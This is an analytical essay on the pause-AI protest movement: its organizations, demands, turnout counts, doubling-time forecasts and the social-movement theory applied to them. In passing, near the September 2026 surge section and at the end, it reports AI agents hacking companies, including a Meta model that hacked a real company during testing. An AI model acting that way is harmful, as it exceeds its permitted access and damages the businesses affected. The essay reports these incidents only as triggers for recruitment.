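# Forecasting the growth and influence of movements to pause or stop AI development

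## The groups trying to pause or stop AI development

Campaigns to pause or stop AI development ask companies or governments to halt, ban or slow the building of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models, and the work of building their successors, are usually called frontier AI. The campaigns began in the spring of 2023, within weeks of the release of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. The groups involved now include a research institute that drafts treaties, a lobbying group that holds no demonstrations, and activists who block office doors.

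The pause movement consists of groups whose main demand is that frontier development halt, either for a time or until stated conditions are met. AI opposition is broader and includes everyone who resists AI for any reason, such as jobs, copyright, surveillance or the data centers where the models run. The two only partly overlap. When Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* came out in November 2025, supporters of PauseAI, the largest protest group, objected to the label "anti-AI", and the editors added a clarification. By the group's own account, most people in PauseAI consider themselves techno-optimists, who want to keep AI tools but stop the race to build something much more powerful.

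### Four demands

The movement takes its name from its demand for a temporary pause, and campaigners have proposed two ways of ending one. The open letter of March 2023 set a period of six months or more. PauseAI would instead end the pause when a condition is met. Joseph Miller, director of its British chapter, wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026) that the chapter seeks a global pause under an international AI Safety Agency, which would decide when developers could safely build more powerful systems. If nobody ever finds a way to make such systems safe, this kind of pause would never end and would be hard to distinguish from a ban.

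A ban on superintelligence would be narrower, covering only systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Companies could keep training better models as long as none reached that level. Opponents object that no one has a precise threshold for when an advanced model becomes a superintelligence. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced another in the United States.

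Stop AI, an American group, wants nobody ever to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, whatever safety research finds. The mildest demand comes from people who ask for a slower pace. They accept that development will continue but want more time between one generation of models and the next. That makes their demand easier to agree to, but it is also harder to check because there is no agreed speed to measure a company against.

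Demands also differ in whom they address. Demands for a treaty address governments, while the marchers of Stop the AI Race, a campaign in San Francisco, asked every chief executive of a major AI lab to commit publicly to a pause if all the other major labs credibly did the same. The writer Robin Sloan (2026) explained in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he joined because someone could conceivably meet this demand. He also quoted a post in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, said it expected to slow or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did so too. That position is already close to the marchers' demand, which makes their success more likely but also less informative, since a promise that depends on every competitor may never take effect.

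### The organizations

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014 by the cosmologist Max Tegmark, the Skype co-creator Jaan Tallinn and others, published the movement's two best-known documents. The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called in March 2023 on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It warned of dangers including propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and loss of control, and asked for regulation, independent audits and the tracking of large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. No general pause followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the danger of extinction from AI, thought six months was far too short, while the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and others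 thought the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing.

The second document, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, is much shorter. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and also "strong public buy-in". Unlike the first document, it sets no fixed period and makes no comparison with a particular model. Public consent is a new formal condition, so a purely technical solution to the safety problem would not be enough to lift the ban. The statement had passed 70,000 signatures by July 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, its signatories were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and major political figures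 from the left and right.

The institute has since spent money on a less drastic message. In February 2026 it announced that it would initially invest six to seven figures in each of several American states, including Iowa and Michigan, in a campaign for AI regulation called Protect What's Human (Future of Life Institute, *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*, 2026). A month later it brought faith groups, conservative media figures, labor unions and progressive organizations together in New Orleans to ratify a joint declaration (Hardin, *Statement of shared principles on AI*, 2026). There the institute was seeking coalition breadth, which is the number of different kinds of groups, across party, class and motive, that act together on a shared demand.

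The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI, a protest group, in Utrecht in May 2023, taking the idea of a pause from the letter two months before. The group reported being active in more than 14 countries (PauseAI 2026). It is a federation whose central body, PauseAI Global, gives new national chapters their first funding. The chapters then become separate legal entities and raise their own money. PauseAI's tactics are lawful and include demonstrations, letters, meetings with legislators, and training weekends for volunteers. It also backs smaller measures, such as a law making AI developers liable for harm, partly to gain credibility. Miller thinks the group's name is a safeguard here, because an organization called PauseAI cannot quietly weaken its demand for a pause.

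Pause AI was a small organization until recently. Miller estimated that the British chapter cost about £100,000 a year in total in early 2026. About 20 volunteers each gave it more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands of people signed up within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning of extinction from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic. People who study social movements call such a moment a trigger event, meaning a sudden, widely noticed event that draws attention to an issue and brings in new people.

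PauseAI US is a separate organization from PauseAI. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads it, and it cooperates with the other chapters only informally. Like PauseAI, it calls for a pause and protests only by legal means, mostly with small gatherings outside company offices.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024. PauseAI says they split off because its leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. Stop AI, based in Oakland, California, practices civil disobedience, and police have arrested members for blocking OpenAI's doors. The group later expelled Kirchner. It is hostile to much of the rest of the field, including Yudkowsky. Research on the radical flank effect examines whether groups like Stop AI increase or decrease support for a movement's more moderate groups.

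ControlAI, which grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup run by Connor Leahy, in 2023, campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence. It buys advertising, such as a blimp over the 2023 AI Safety Summit, and lobbies legislators individually. Transformer described ControlAI's most notable achievement as a statement on the risk of extinction from AI that British MPs and Lords signed. ControlAI organizes no demonstrations, so protest attendance does not measure its size.

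The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is by far the oldest of these groups. Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 under another name, and for most of its history it did technical research on how to make advanced AI safe. It now argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI has a research staff but no mass membership. It supplies the movement with arguments and texts, and PauseAI UK generally defers to it for draft treaties and the details of enforcement.

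Pull the Plug marches alongside the pause movement but is not fully part of it. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, set it up in Britain in late 2025, according to Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*. It wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and these might or might not choose a pause. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, the group complained of surveillance, stolen copyright, misinformation and environmental damage, all harms of existing AI, and invited people to march in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs.

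Humans First, active in the United States by early 2026, recruits on the right, though it started out nonpartisan, with separate organizers for progressives and conservatives. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who helped obtain the permit for the rally before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021, joined to reach conservatives and became its chair in April 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Humans First's typical tactic is the town hall meeting. Spitfire News counted nine in less than a month, including four in Florida cities in the first week. The group targets AI companies and has no single demand as definite as PauseAI's. Humans in Control is a separate group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026 as a cross-partisan organization. It wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Its nearer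 goal is to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 American election.

Residents near planned data centers and some AI company employees share some of these aims but belong to none of the groups. The residents object to the use of water, power and land, and many would object just as much if the models inside were harmless. Some do join protests. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026) reports that 35 people came by coach from north Devon to the London march of December 5, 2026. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* to ask the American government to back work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Most of them continue to build the technology. Counting either the residents or the employees as part of the pause movement would make it look far larger and credit it with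 pressure it did not create.

### Growth and effect

Most people who agree with a cause do nothing to advance it. Social scientists have three classic explanations of when a movement arises anyway. In the 1970s, John McCarthy and Mayer Zald stressed mobilization, or how people who agree with a cause come to give it time, money or presence. They argued that mobilization depends more on organizations and resources than on the depth of a grievance. From the 1980s, David Snow and Robert Benford studied framing, the way a movement describes a problem, its cause, its remedy and the reason to act. Other scholars looked outside the movement to the political opportunity structure, meaning the features of a political system, such as access, allies and divisions among elites, that make collective action more or less likely to arise and succeed.

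Miller's strategy for PauseAI UK relies almost entirely on mobilization theory. He expects AI progress to frighten people without much help from campaigners, and thinks the chapter's job is to turn that fear into organized action.

The size of the movement does not measure its counterfactual influence, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The 2023 letter got 30,000 signatures but did not lead to a pause. In August 2025, PauseAI UK got only about 60 politicians to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, over broken safety commitments. The company had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. A couple of months after the open letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, but Google may also have planned to do this anyway, and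 the order of events is not enough to determine which.

A forecast therefore needs separate estimates of how large a movement will grow and what effect it would have at that size. Miller describes two ways PauseAI UK could gain influence, which require very different numbers of people. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers press members of Parliament as a trade lobby would. In the other, a million people march on Westminster after an AI catastrophe.

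### Public actions, 2023–2026

- **May 2023:** PauseAI holds its first protest, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.
- **October 21, 2023:** PauseAI supporters protest in several countries, an event that Campaign for AI Safety (2023) publicized along with the next one.
- **November 1, 2023:** PauseAI protests at Bletchley Park, England, where governments are holding the first AI Safety Summit.
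- **May 13, 2024:** Protests take place in 13 countries, a week before the second summit, in Seoul, as Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development*, reported.
- **February 9, 2025:** PauseAI gathers in Parliament Square, London, an event covered by Jones, in *Warning… 'governments are racing ahead' with AI*.
- **September 2025:** Three people, Reichstadter among them, go on hunger strike outside AI company offices.
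- **February 28, 2026:** PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug lead a joint march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google.
- **July 11, 2026:** Stop the AI Race marches in San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's.
- **September 15, 2026:** PauseAI UK demonstrates outside Downing Street after Coxon's warning.
- **November 14, 2026:** Marches take place in several cities on the same day.
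- **November 21, 2026:** PauseAI UK rallies about 1,000 people in London and marches from the BBC to Downing Street for a treaty to halt frontier training, according to Ciudad CCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.
- **December 5, 2026:** Pull the Plug leads hundreds through central London in the March Against the Machines, which Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, describes as organized jointly with Extinction Rebellion.

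## How the movement's growth is measured

Whether the pause movement is growing, and how fast, depends on what one counts. The usual measures are protest turnout, sign-ups, active volunteers, chapters, petition signatures, income and support in polls, and they can follow very different trends. In the week of September 2026 when tens of thousands of people were signing up with PauseAI UK, about two dozen protesters came to a rally in San Francisco, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

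Growth here means the rate at which one of these quantities changes between two dates. Campaigners usually express it as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. If a crowd goes from N₁ to N₂ people in t months, then

doubling time = t ÷ log₂(N₂ ÷ N₁).

A protest that grows from 100 people to 800 in a year has doubled three times, so its doubling time is four months. That doubling time means little unless the two counts come from similar events and were made in the same way.

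### What each indicator can show

Turnout is a fairly good sign of commitment, because attending a protest means giving up part of a day and being seen in public, which is harder than clicking a button. But turnout also depends on the weather, the day of the week and how hard the organizers worked. Miller said PauseAI UK's February 2025 protest was small because he had been busy and had put far less work into it than into others.

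Signing up takes almost no effort. More than 100 people registered for a PauseAI protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, but perhaps 75 came. The total number of sign-ups also cannot fall unless people remove themselves, so it can keep rising while interest fades. Petition signatures have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement drew far more signatures than its 2023 letter, but the two made different demands, and the same person could sign both.

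A count of active volunteers, the people who do the work between protests, is probably the best guide to what a group can do in the near term, but it is hard to decide who qualifies. Miller's count of about 20 excluded time spent at events, while for the 10,000 he hopes to have one day, he proposed a threshold of five hours a month, including events. Growing from 20 to 10,000 would take about nine doublings, or a little over five years at seven months per doubling, but the two figures use somewhat different definitions of an active volunteer.

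The number of chapters or countries measures how widely the movement has spread. In October 2023 the announcement *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* listed seven locations in six countries. By May 2024 there were protests in 13 countries, and PauseAI now says it is active in more than 14. By this measure the movement has barely grown in two and a half years, though its London crowds have become many times larger. A chapter can also be very small. Foot quotes Miller as saying that at the first PauseAI UK protest, in 2023, "There were just the two of us."

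Income determines how many staff a group can employ, which matters a great deal if McCarthy and Zald were right that mobilization depends on resources. But it is a poor measure of popularity. Until early 2026 all of PauseAI UK's money came from PauseAI Global, and one large grant could have doubled its budget without adding any supporters.

Polls produce by far the largest numbers. They measure how many people might be open to recruitment, but answering requires no commitment, and the results shift with the wording of the question. If support in polls rises while turnout stays flat, the movement has gained sympathizers but is no better at mobilizing them.

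### Turnout in London and San Francisco

London has the longest series of attendance counts. Jones estimated that around 20 people attended the February 2025 protest. Estimates for the June 2025 protest range from about 60 to 75, though Transformer later put attendance at "just a few dozen".

For the march of February 28, 2026, PauseAI announced more than 300 people and its co-organizer, Pull the Plug, announced 500. According to Transformer, 300 was the estimated peak, while 500 was the total for the whole day, including an assembly after the march. Because people arrive and leave, a day's total is higher than the peak, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. Miller also warned that the 300 was highly uncertain because this was the group's first protest too large for anyone to see everybody at once.

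The largest number in the series, about 1,000 people at PauseAI UK's London rally of November 21, 2026, has the weakest sourcing. It was reported by Ciudad CCS, a Caracas newspaper. Mills, writing for a small AI news site, also gives around 1,000, but names no city and does not say who counted. Mills credits PauseAI with the claim that this was its largest rally to date, so the number may also come from the group. It is plausible after the autumn's surge in sign-ups, but neither outlet is a first-hand or established source for the size of a London crowd. Mills and Murden, who covered the event for *Socialist Worker*, both report that a march by Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion two weeks later drew only "hundreds".

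Reported turnout at protests in San Francisco has risen and fallen. Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026) reported nearly 200 people at the march on March 21, 2026, while Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) described "dozens". Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported hundreds at the July march. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its offices and police arrested four for blocking the entrance, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, mentions AI researchers among the protesters.

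| Date | Place | Estimated turnout | Who gives the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | Miller, in Foot |
| November 2023 | Probably Bletchley Park | About 20 | A critic of Miller's growth claim |
| May 2024 | London | About 20 | The same critic |
| February 9, 2025 | London | About 20 | Jones |
| June 30, 2025 | London | 60 to 75 | Two outside observers |
| February 28, 2026 | London | 300 at peak, 500 over the day | Transformer, Pull the Plug |
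| November 21, 2026 | London | About 1,000 | Ciudad CCS, Mills |
| December 5, 2026 | London | Hundreds | Murden, Mills |
| March 21, 2026 | San Francisco | Dozens to nearly 200 | Republic World, Tech Newsday |
| July 11, 2026 | San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter |
| September 17, 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| November 19, 2026 | San Francisco | More than 100 | Focal News |

The San Francisco marches in March and July fell on Saturdays, while the September and November protests were on Thursdays, when most people work. Counts from a single city also miss protests spread across many places, such as the nationwide one in October 2026 that KQED covered in *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

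### The seven-month claim

In early 2026 Miller wrote that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had grown "(very) roughly" exponentially, doubling about every seven months. The table shows a similar rate. Attendance rose fifteenfold, from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026, which is 3.9 doublings in 28 months, or one every 7.1 months.

A critic who wanted PauseAI UK to keep its funding objected that the last number was not comparable with the others, because Pull the Plug had co-organized the February march and, by Miller's own account, brought about half the crowd. The critic counted only people who had come to ask for a pause, got roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 over two and a half years, and did not think this was clearly exponential. The first and last counts give a doubling time of about 9.6 months, but growth was uneven. The crowd stayed about the same size at first, then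 doubled, then nearly quadrupled.

The critic's series gives no dates for its four numbers, and the 40 does not fit the critic's estimate of about 75 for June 2025. The 20s may also be too low, because the critic called the February 2025 turnout, which Jones put at 20, surprisingly small. Miller has said only that no protest before spring 2025 reached 50 people. If 40 people came in November 2023, even the full February crowd of 300 implies a doubling time of 9.6 months, not seven.

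Miller conceded that the comments were basically valid and said he had not meant seven months as a precise figure. But he thought 150 was too low for February, because PauseAI had more sign-ups than Pull the Plug and many marchers supported both groups. He stood by his claim that the protests were growing at an accelerating rate.

The November rally happened after this exchange, so it gives a rough test of both estimates. If attendance started at 300 and doubled every seven months, about 710 people would have come on November 21. If it started at 150 and doubled every 9.6 months, as the critic's numbers imply, about 280 would have come. If 1,000 people really came, both estimates were too low, and Miller was right that growth was accelerating. But interest surged in September, between the two events, and a single surge isn't evidence of a steady growth rate.

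### From a thousand to a million

A crowd of 1,000 has to double almost exactly ten times to reach the million in Miller's imagined march on Westminster. When that would happen depends on the doubling time, and the estimated doubling time since February depends on the estimate used for February's turnout.

| Assumption | Doubling time | One million reached |
|---|---|---|
| 150 in February (pause supporters only) | 3.2 months | Mid-2029 |
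| 300 in February (peak crowd) | 5.0 months | Early 2031 |
| Miller's long-run rate | 7 months | Autumn 2032 |
| 500 in February (whole day) | 8.7 months | Early 2034 |

A disagreement about the size of one crowd therefore moves the projected date of reaching a million by more than four years. The November figure matters just as much. If the true number was 600 rather than 1,000, the doubling time from 300 was 8.7 months, and reaching a million would take even longer.

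Each of the February estimates in the table uses only two points, and an exponential curve can be drawn through any two points. Using more of the series does not help much. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of six London-area counts (20, 20, 20, 60, 300 and 1,000) gives a doubling time of about six months. The 95 percent range, which assumes that the counts are accurate and the errors random, is about four to fourteen months. A march would reach a million people in early 2030 with a four-month doubling time and in late 2038 with a fourteen-month one.

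The fit also excludes the December 5 march because Pull the Plug does not demand a pause. That is defensible, but the fit includes the February march, which Pull the Plug co-organized. Choices like this tend to favor growth because people remember and report the largest events, and a list of record crowds can only go up. Even if protest sizes varied at random with no trend, the first six events would include between two and three records on average, counting the first. Such random variation cannot produce a fiftyfold increase, but it can produce records, so the "largest ever" AI protests that organizers have announced since October 2023 are weak evidence of growth.

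Miller expects a million people to march in Westminster only after an AI catastrophe, not through steady doubling. His critic extended the seven-month doubling trend to February 2029, a date associated with forecasts of AI that outperforms top human experts, and got about 10,000 people. Starting from the reported 1,000 in November 2026 gives about 14,500. The catastrophe would therefore have to multiply the crowd by 70 to 100 to reach a million, and the doubling time provides little evidence about whether it would.

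Attendance at a comparable rally in November 2027 would be much better evidence of the growth rate than the present numbers are. About 1,800 people would come if the doubling time is fourteen months, about 3,300 if it is seven months, and more than 13,000 if it is 3.2 months.

### Why growth curves bend

No movement doubles indefinitely, if only because it runs out of people, and a million marchers would already be about one in seventy of Britain's population. The simplest model of this limit is the logistic curve, in which growth slows in proportion to the share of potential recruits who have already joined. If only 10,000 people in Britain would ever attend a pause protest, a crowd of 1,000 would be growing just 10% more slowly than it would with no limit. The counts are too rough to detect such a small difference, so the existing data fit a ceiling of 10,000 about as well as one of several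 million.

Miller's own theory of growth also implies that doubling times would lengthen from the start unless evidence accumulated ever faster. He pictures people spread along a bell curve by how much evidence they need before becoming concerned about superhuman AI. As AI improves, more people become concerned, but each doubling takes more new evidence than the one before. Going from one person in a million to two takes a shift of about 0.14 standard deviations, while going from 10 percent of the population to 20 percent takes 0.44. Miller does expect evidence to accumulate ever faster, since he thinks AI capabilities are growing exponentially.

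Recruiting through acquaintances works well at first, but in a close-knit community the same names soon come up again. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, a participant's account of a San Francisco march, suggests that the next march could grow by moving from "friends of friends" to their friends. The participant wanted to reach the millions of Americans who worry about the speed of AI development, and noticed that far more people were sitting in Dolores Park that day than had joined the march.

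Public attention tends to fade even when plenty of people remain to recruit. The economist Anthony Downs described this pattern in 1972 as the issue-attention cycle. At first, only experts and activists care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people become enthusiastic about solving it. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, though Downs thought it usually settled somewhat above its original level. A pause would clearly require such sacrifices, since users would wait longer for better products and investors could lose a lot of money.

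Downs's model is better at predicting that attention will fall than at predicting how far or for how long. His main example was the environment. The sociologist Riley Dunlap found that American concern about the environment did decline in the 1970s but rose strongly again in the 1980s.

The political scientist Sidney Tarrow found a similar rise and fall in protest itself, which he called a protest cycle. In *Democracy and Disorder* (1989), he used newspaper reports to follow Italian protests from 1965 to 1975. Early protesters showed others that action was possible, and unrest spread from students and workers to groups that had been quiet. Later, most participants grew tired, some organizers moved into conventional politics, and a few small groups turned to violence. In his theory, a movement's growth depends partly on how much other protest is going on, so the pause movement could gain from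 a general wave of anger at technology companies and shrink when that wave passed. The theory describes past waves well, but it does not predict when a wave will peak or how large it will be.

Fridays for Future, the school climate strikes that Greta Thunberg began alone in August 2018, went through a fast version of this. Its German branch is a good comparison because the same organizers published estimates for similar nationwide strikes over several years.

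| Date | Participants in Germany, by the organizers' estimates |
|---|---|
| March 15, 2019 | 300,000 |
| May 24, 2019 | 320,000 |
| September 20, 2019 | 1,400,000 |
| November 29, 2019 | 630,000 |
| September 24, 2021 | 620,000 |
| September 23, 2022 | 280,000 |
| September 15, 2023 | 250,000 |
| September 20, 2024 | 75,000 |

Strike turnout in Germany doubled about every 2.8 months between March and September 2019, then fell by more than half in the next ten weeks, before the COVID-19 pandemic made large gatherings impossible. By 2024 it was about 95 percent below its peak. If the 2019 growth rate had continued, the entire German population would have been on strike by early 2021.

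Crowds at the German climate strikes shrank after 2019 even though the climate kept warming, so a worsening problem is not enough by itself to keep a protest movement growing. Miller's expectation that AI progress will keep bringing him recruits could still be right, because AI is changing much faster than the climate and may cause new alarms before people have forgotten the last one.

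## How concern becomes participation

Many more people worry about AI than protest against it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why such a gap is normal. Everyone benefits if a campaign succeeds, including people who stayed at home, and one more marcher almost never decides the outcome. Someone who cares only about the result therefore has little reason to take part. A pause on frontier AI is an extreme case, because preventing extinction would save everyone, whether or not they had marched.

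### Resources and grievances

McCarthy and Zald set out resource mobilization theory in a 1977 article. They assumed that almost every society contains enough discontent to supply a movement. They distinguished adherents, who agree with a movement's goals, from constituents, who give it money, time or other resources. To turn adherents into constituents, somebody has to keep a list of names, book a hall and telephone people the night before. The theory predicts that a movement will grow when organizations have the resources to do this, even if people are no angrier than before.

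In an early test, Craig Jenkins and Charles Perrow compared two union drives among California farm workers, one that failed in the late 1940s and early 1950s and a successful one that the United Farm Workers began in 1965. Pay and conditions were bad during both. They argued that the main change was outside help, as churches, other unions and liberal groups gave the second campaign money, staff and support for its boycotts.

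Personal networks may matter as much as money. Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the 1964 project that took mostly white Northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters. Everyone who applied believed in the cause, but about a quarter of those accepted withdrew before the project began. The students who went had more friends who were going and more experience of activism than those who withdrew, and these differences were larger than any difference in conviction.

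In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal from mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes say that PauseAI bases its recruiting on findings like McAdam's. PauseAI's organizers train other organizers, who recruit people they know. The appeal cites Damon Centola's finding that people rarely take a difficult public stand until they have heard the case from several people they trust. Easier actions, such as signing a petition, can spread among strangers.

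One objection to resource mobilization theory is that funding often follows protest. McAdam found that outside donations to American civil rights organizations rose mostly after protest had spread, so part of the link between funding and mobilization exists because protest attracts money.

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward went further in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). They studied American movements of unemployed people, industrial workers, Black Southerners and welfare recipients, and concluded that the poor won concessions through strikes, riots and other disruption when ordinary life had already broken down. They argued that building formal membership organizations drew energy away from disruption and made leaders dependent on elites. Critics replied that even protests that looked spontaneous had organization behind them. Black churches, for instance, gave the Montgomery bus boycott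 leaders, money and meeting places. Piven and Cloward's argument is therefore stronger against large professional staffs than against organization in general. It is also hard to apply to PauseAI, because hardly anyone outside the AI companies can stop a training run by walking out, as factory workers could stop production.

The sociologist Edward Walsh identified an exception that bears more directly on AI. He studied communities near the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. People who had lived quietly beside the plant for years formed protest groups within weeks. Walsh called the accident a "suddenly imposed grievance". It abruptly increased discontent, which McCarthy and Zald had treated as roughly constant.

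Plans for data centers seem to have a similar effect. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the roughly 300 people at the London march of February 2026 with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that drew more than 1,800 signatures against a proposed data center and reportedly stopped it. Signing is much easier than marching, so the comparison exaggerates the difference. But the same post reports that some town hall meetings about data centers have had to move outdoors to fit everyone, and going to a meeting takes about as much effort as going to a protest.

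### The 1983 Dutch peace demonstration

Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured where people drop out between agreeing with a cause and acting on it. On October 29, 1983, about 550,000 people demonstrated in The Hague against the deployment of American cruise missiles in the Netherlands. Klandermans and Oegema telephoned just over a hundred residents of a town near Amsterdam before and after the demonstration.

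| Stage | Share of all residents | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathized with the demonstration's aims | 74% | 26% |
| Were also reached by an attempt to mobilize them | 59% | 20% |
| Also intended to go | 10% | 83% |
| Went | 4% | 60% |

By far the most people dropped out between hearing about the demonstration and deciding to go. Six in ten of those who decided to go then stayed home. Illness, work and family duties kept some of them away, and these obstacles more easily stopped people who were weakly motivated.

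Four percent of the sample is only about five people, but the figure is plausible because the 550,000 participants were also just under 4 percent of the Dutch population. Reaching 59 percent of a town must have taken a lot of organization. The Interchurch Peace Council, which was central to the campaign, had about 400 local groups, and trade unions and political parties helped.

Judging by these numbers, persuading still more people would have done little for turnout. If every resident had sympathized and the same share had dropped out at each later step, attendance would have risen from 4 percent to 5.4 percent. Doubling the share of people reached by organizers who then decided to go would have raised it to 8 percent. This supports Miller's strategy, in *One year of PauseAI UK*, of organizing people who are already worried.

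### Thresholds and hidden preferences

People also watch what others do before deciding whether to join. In Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model, each person joins once a certain number of others have.

Imagine 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of zero and will riot alone. Another will join once one person is rioting, another needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which brings in the second. The two of them bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the second person's threshold were two instead of one, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join them. A survey of opinions would hardly distinguish the two crowds, because they differ only in one person's threshold.

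Timur Kuran added that people often conceal what they want, a practice he called preference falsification. In his account of the East European revolutions of 1989, each person weighed the discomfort of hiding an opinion against the danger of expressing it. Since nobody could see anyone else's threshold, neither the governments nor their opponents knew how close a revolution was. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a revolution. 5 percent said yes, while 76 percent said it had surprised them completely.

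Researchers can rarely measure thresholds in advance, and almost any outcome fits some set of thresholds afterwards. This makes threshold models more useful for explaining why forecasts of protest fail than for making forecasts.

Miller's bell curve is also a threshold model, but his thresholds concern evidence about AI, so concern rises fairly smoothly as AI improves. Growth is much less smooth if people's decisions to join also depend on how many others have joined, as in Granovetter's model. Suppose the typical person joins once 25 percent of the population has, and thresholds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A few people would act alone, and participation would settle at about 0.8 percent. If worrying news lowered the average threshold to 22 percent, participation would rise to about 2.7 percent. If the average fell one more point, to 21 percent,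 each group of newcomers would lead more people to join until nearly everyone had. These numbers are invented, and real people watch their friends more than the whole population. But a movement with thresholds like these could look stuck for years and then grow suddenly after a small change in AI itself.

PauseAI hopes for something like this. Da Rui and Fournes compare public concern about AI to an empty restaurant that nobody wants to be the first to enter. They expect a cascade once enough respectable people have spoken up. They write that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with their position at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026 but asked for more public support.

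Kuran's argument fits politicians like Bricmont better than it fits ordinary citizens. In a democracy, people risk almost nothing by telling a pollster that AI is frightening, and many do. Most of their concern is open, but they don't act on it.

### PauseAI's finances

PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and mid-2026, or about $200,000 a year, and expected to run out of money in October 2026. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, and Da Rui said it needed $300,000 a year to survive. With about $1 million a year, it would hire more organizers and start chapters in Asia, and with $3.5 million it would also run its first paid campaigns. Fournes was more than 80 percent confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement in under two years. Ten times its average spending would be about $2 million a year.

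If resource mobilization theory is right, that money would make a large difference. About 200 people a month were applying to volunteer, which da Rui and Fournes say was more than the federation could take in, although some chapters had room. They were appealing for donations, so they had a reason to say this. Miller has made a similar claim about Britain. He estimates that the chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society is about 20 percent with his current staff and 50 percent with a staff of ten.

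An Australian volunteer who replied to the appeal gave an example of how organization can help. The volunteer had spent about six hours drafting a first email to a politician. Newcomers to the Australian chapter now get sample emails and can take an experienced volunteer to their first meeting.

PauseAI France best supports the view that money produces growth. It has more than 100 paying members, pays its own staff, and started ten local groups between December 2025 and mid-2026. But growth also makes it easier for a chapter to raise money, so the growth may have produced the funding.

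PauseAI UK's funding from PauseAI Global was due to end in June 2026, and it had no replacement when Miller appealed for donations in the spring, but it still organized protests in September and November. It is unclear who paid for them, or whether PauseAI Global found new donors before October. The November rally is weak evidence about PauseAI Global's funding, because national chapters now raise their own money.

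### The surge of September 2026

Campaigners were already using hacks by AI models to recruit before September. In August, the campaign group WeMove Europe's petition *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) called for a temporary pause after a Meta model hacked a real company. CNN reported that month that the model did this during testing. WeMove counted it as the third such case in a few weeks.

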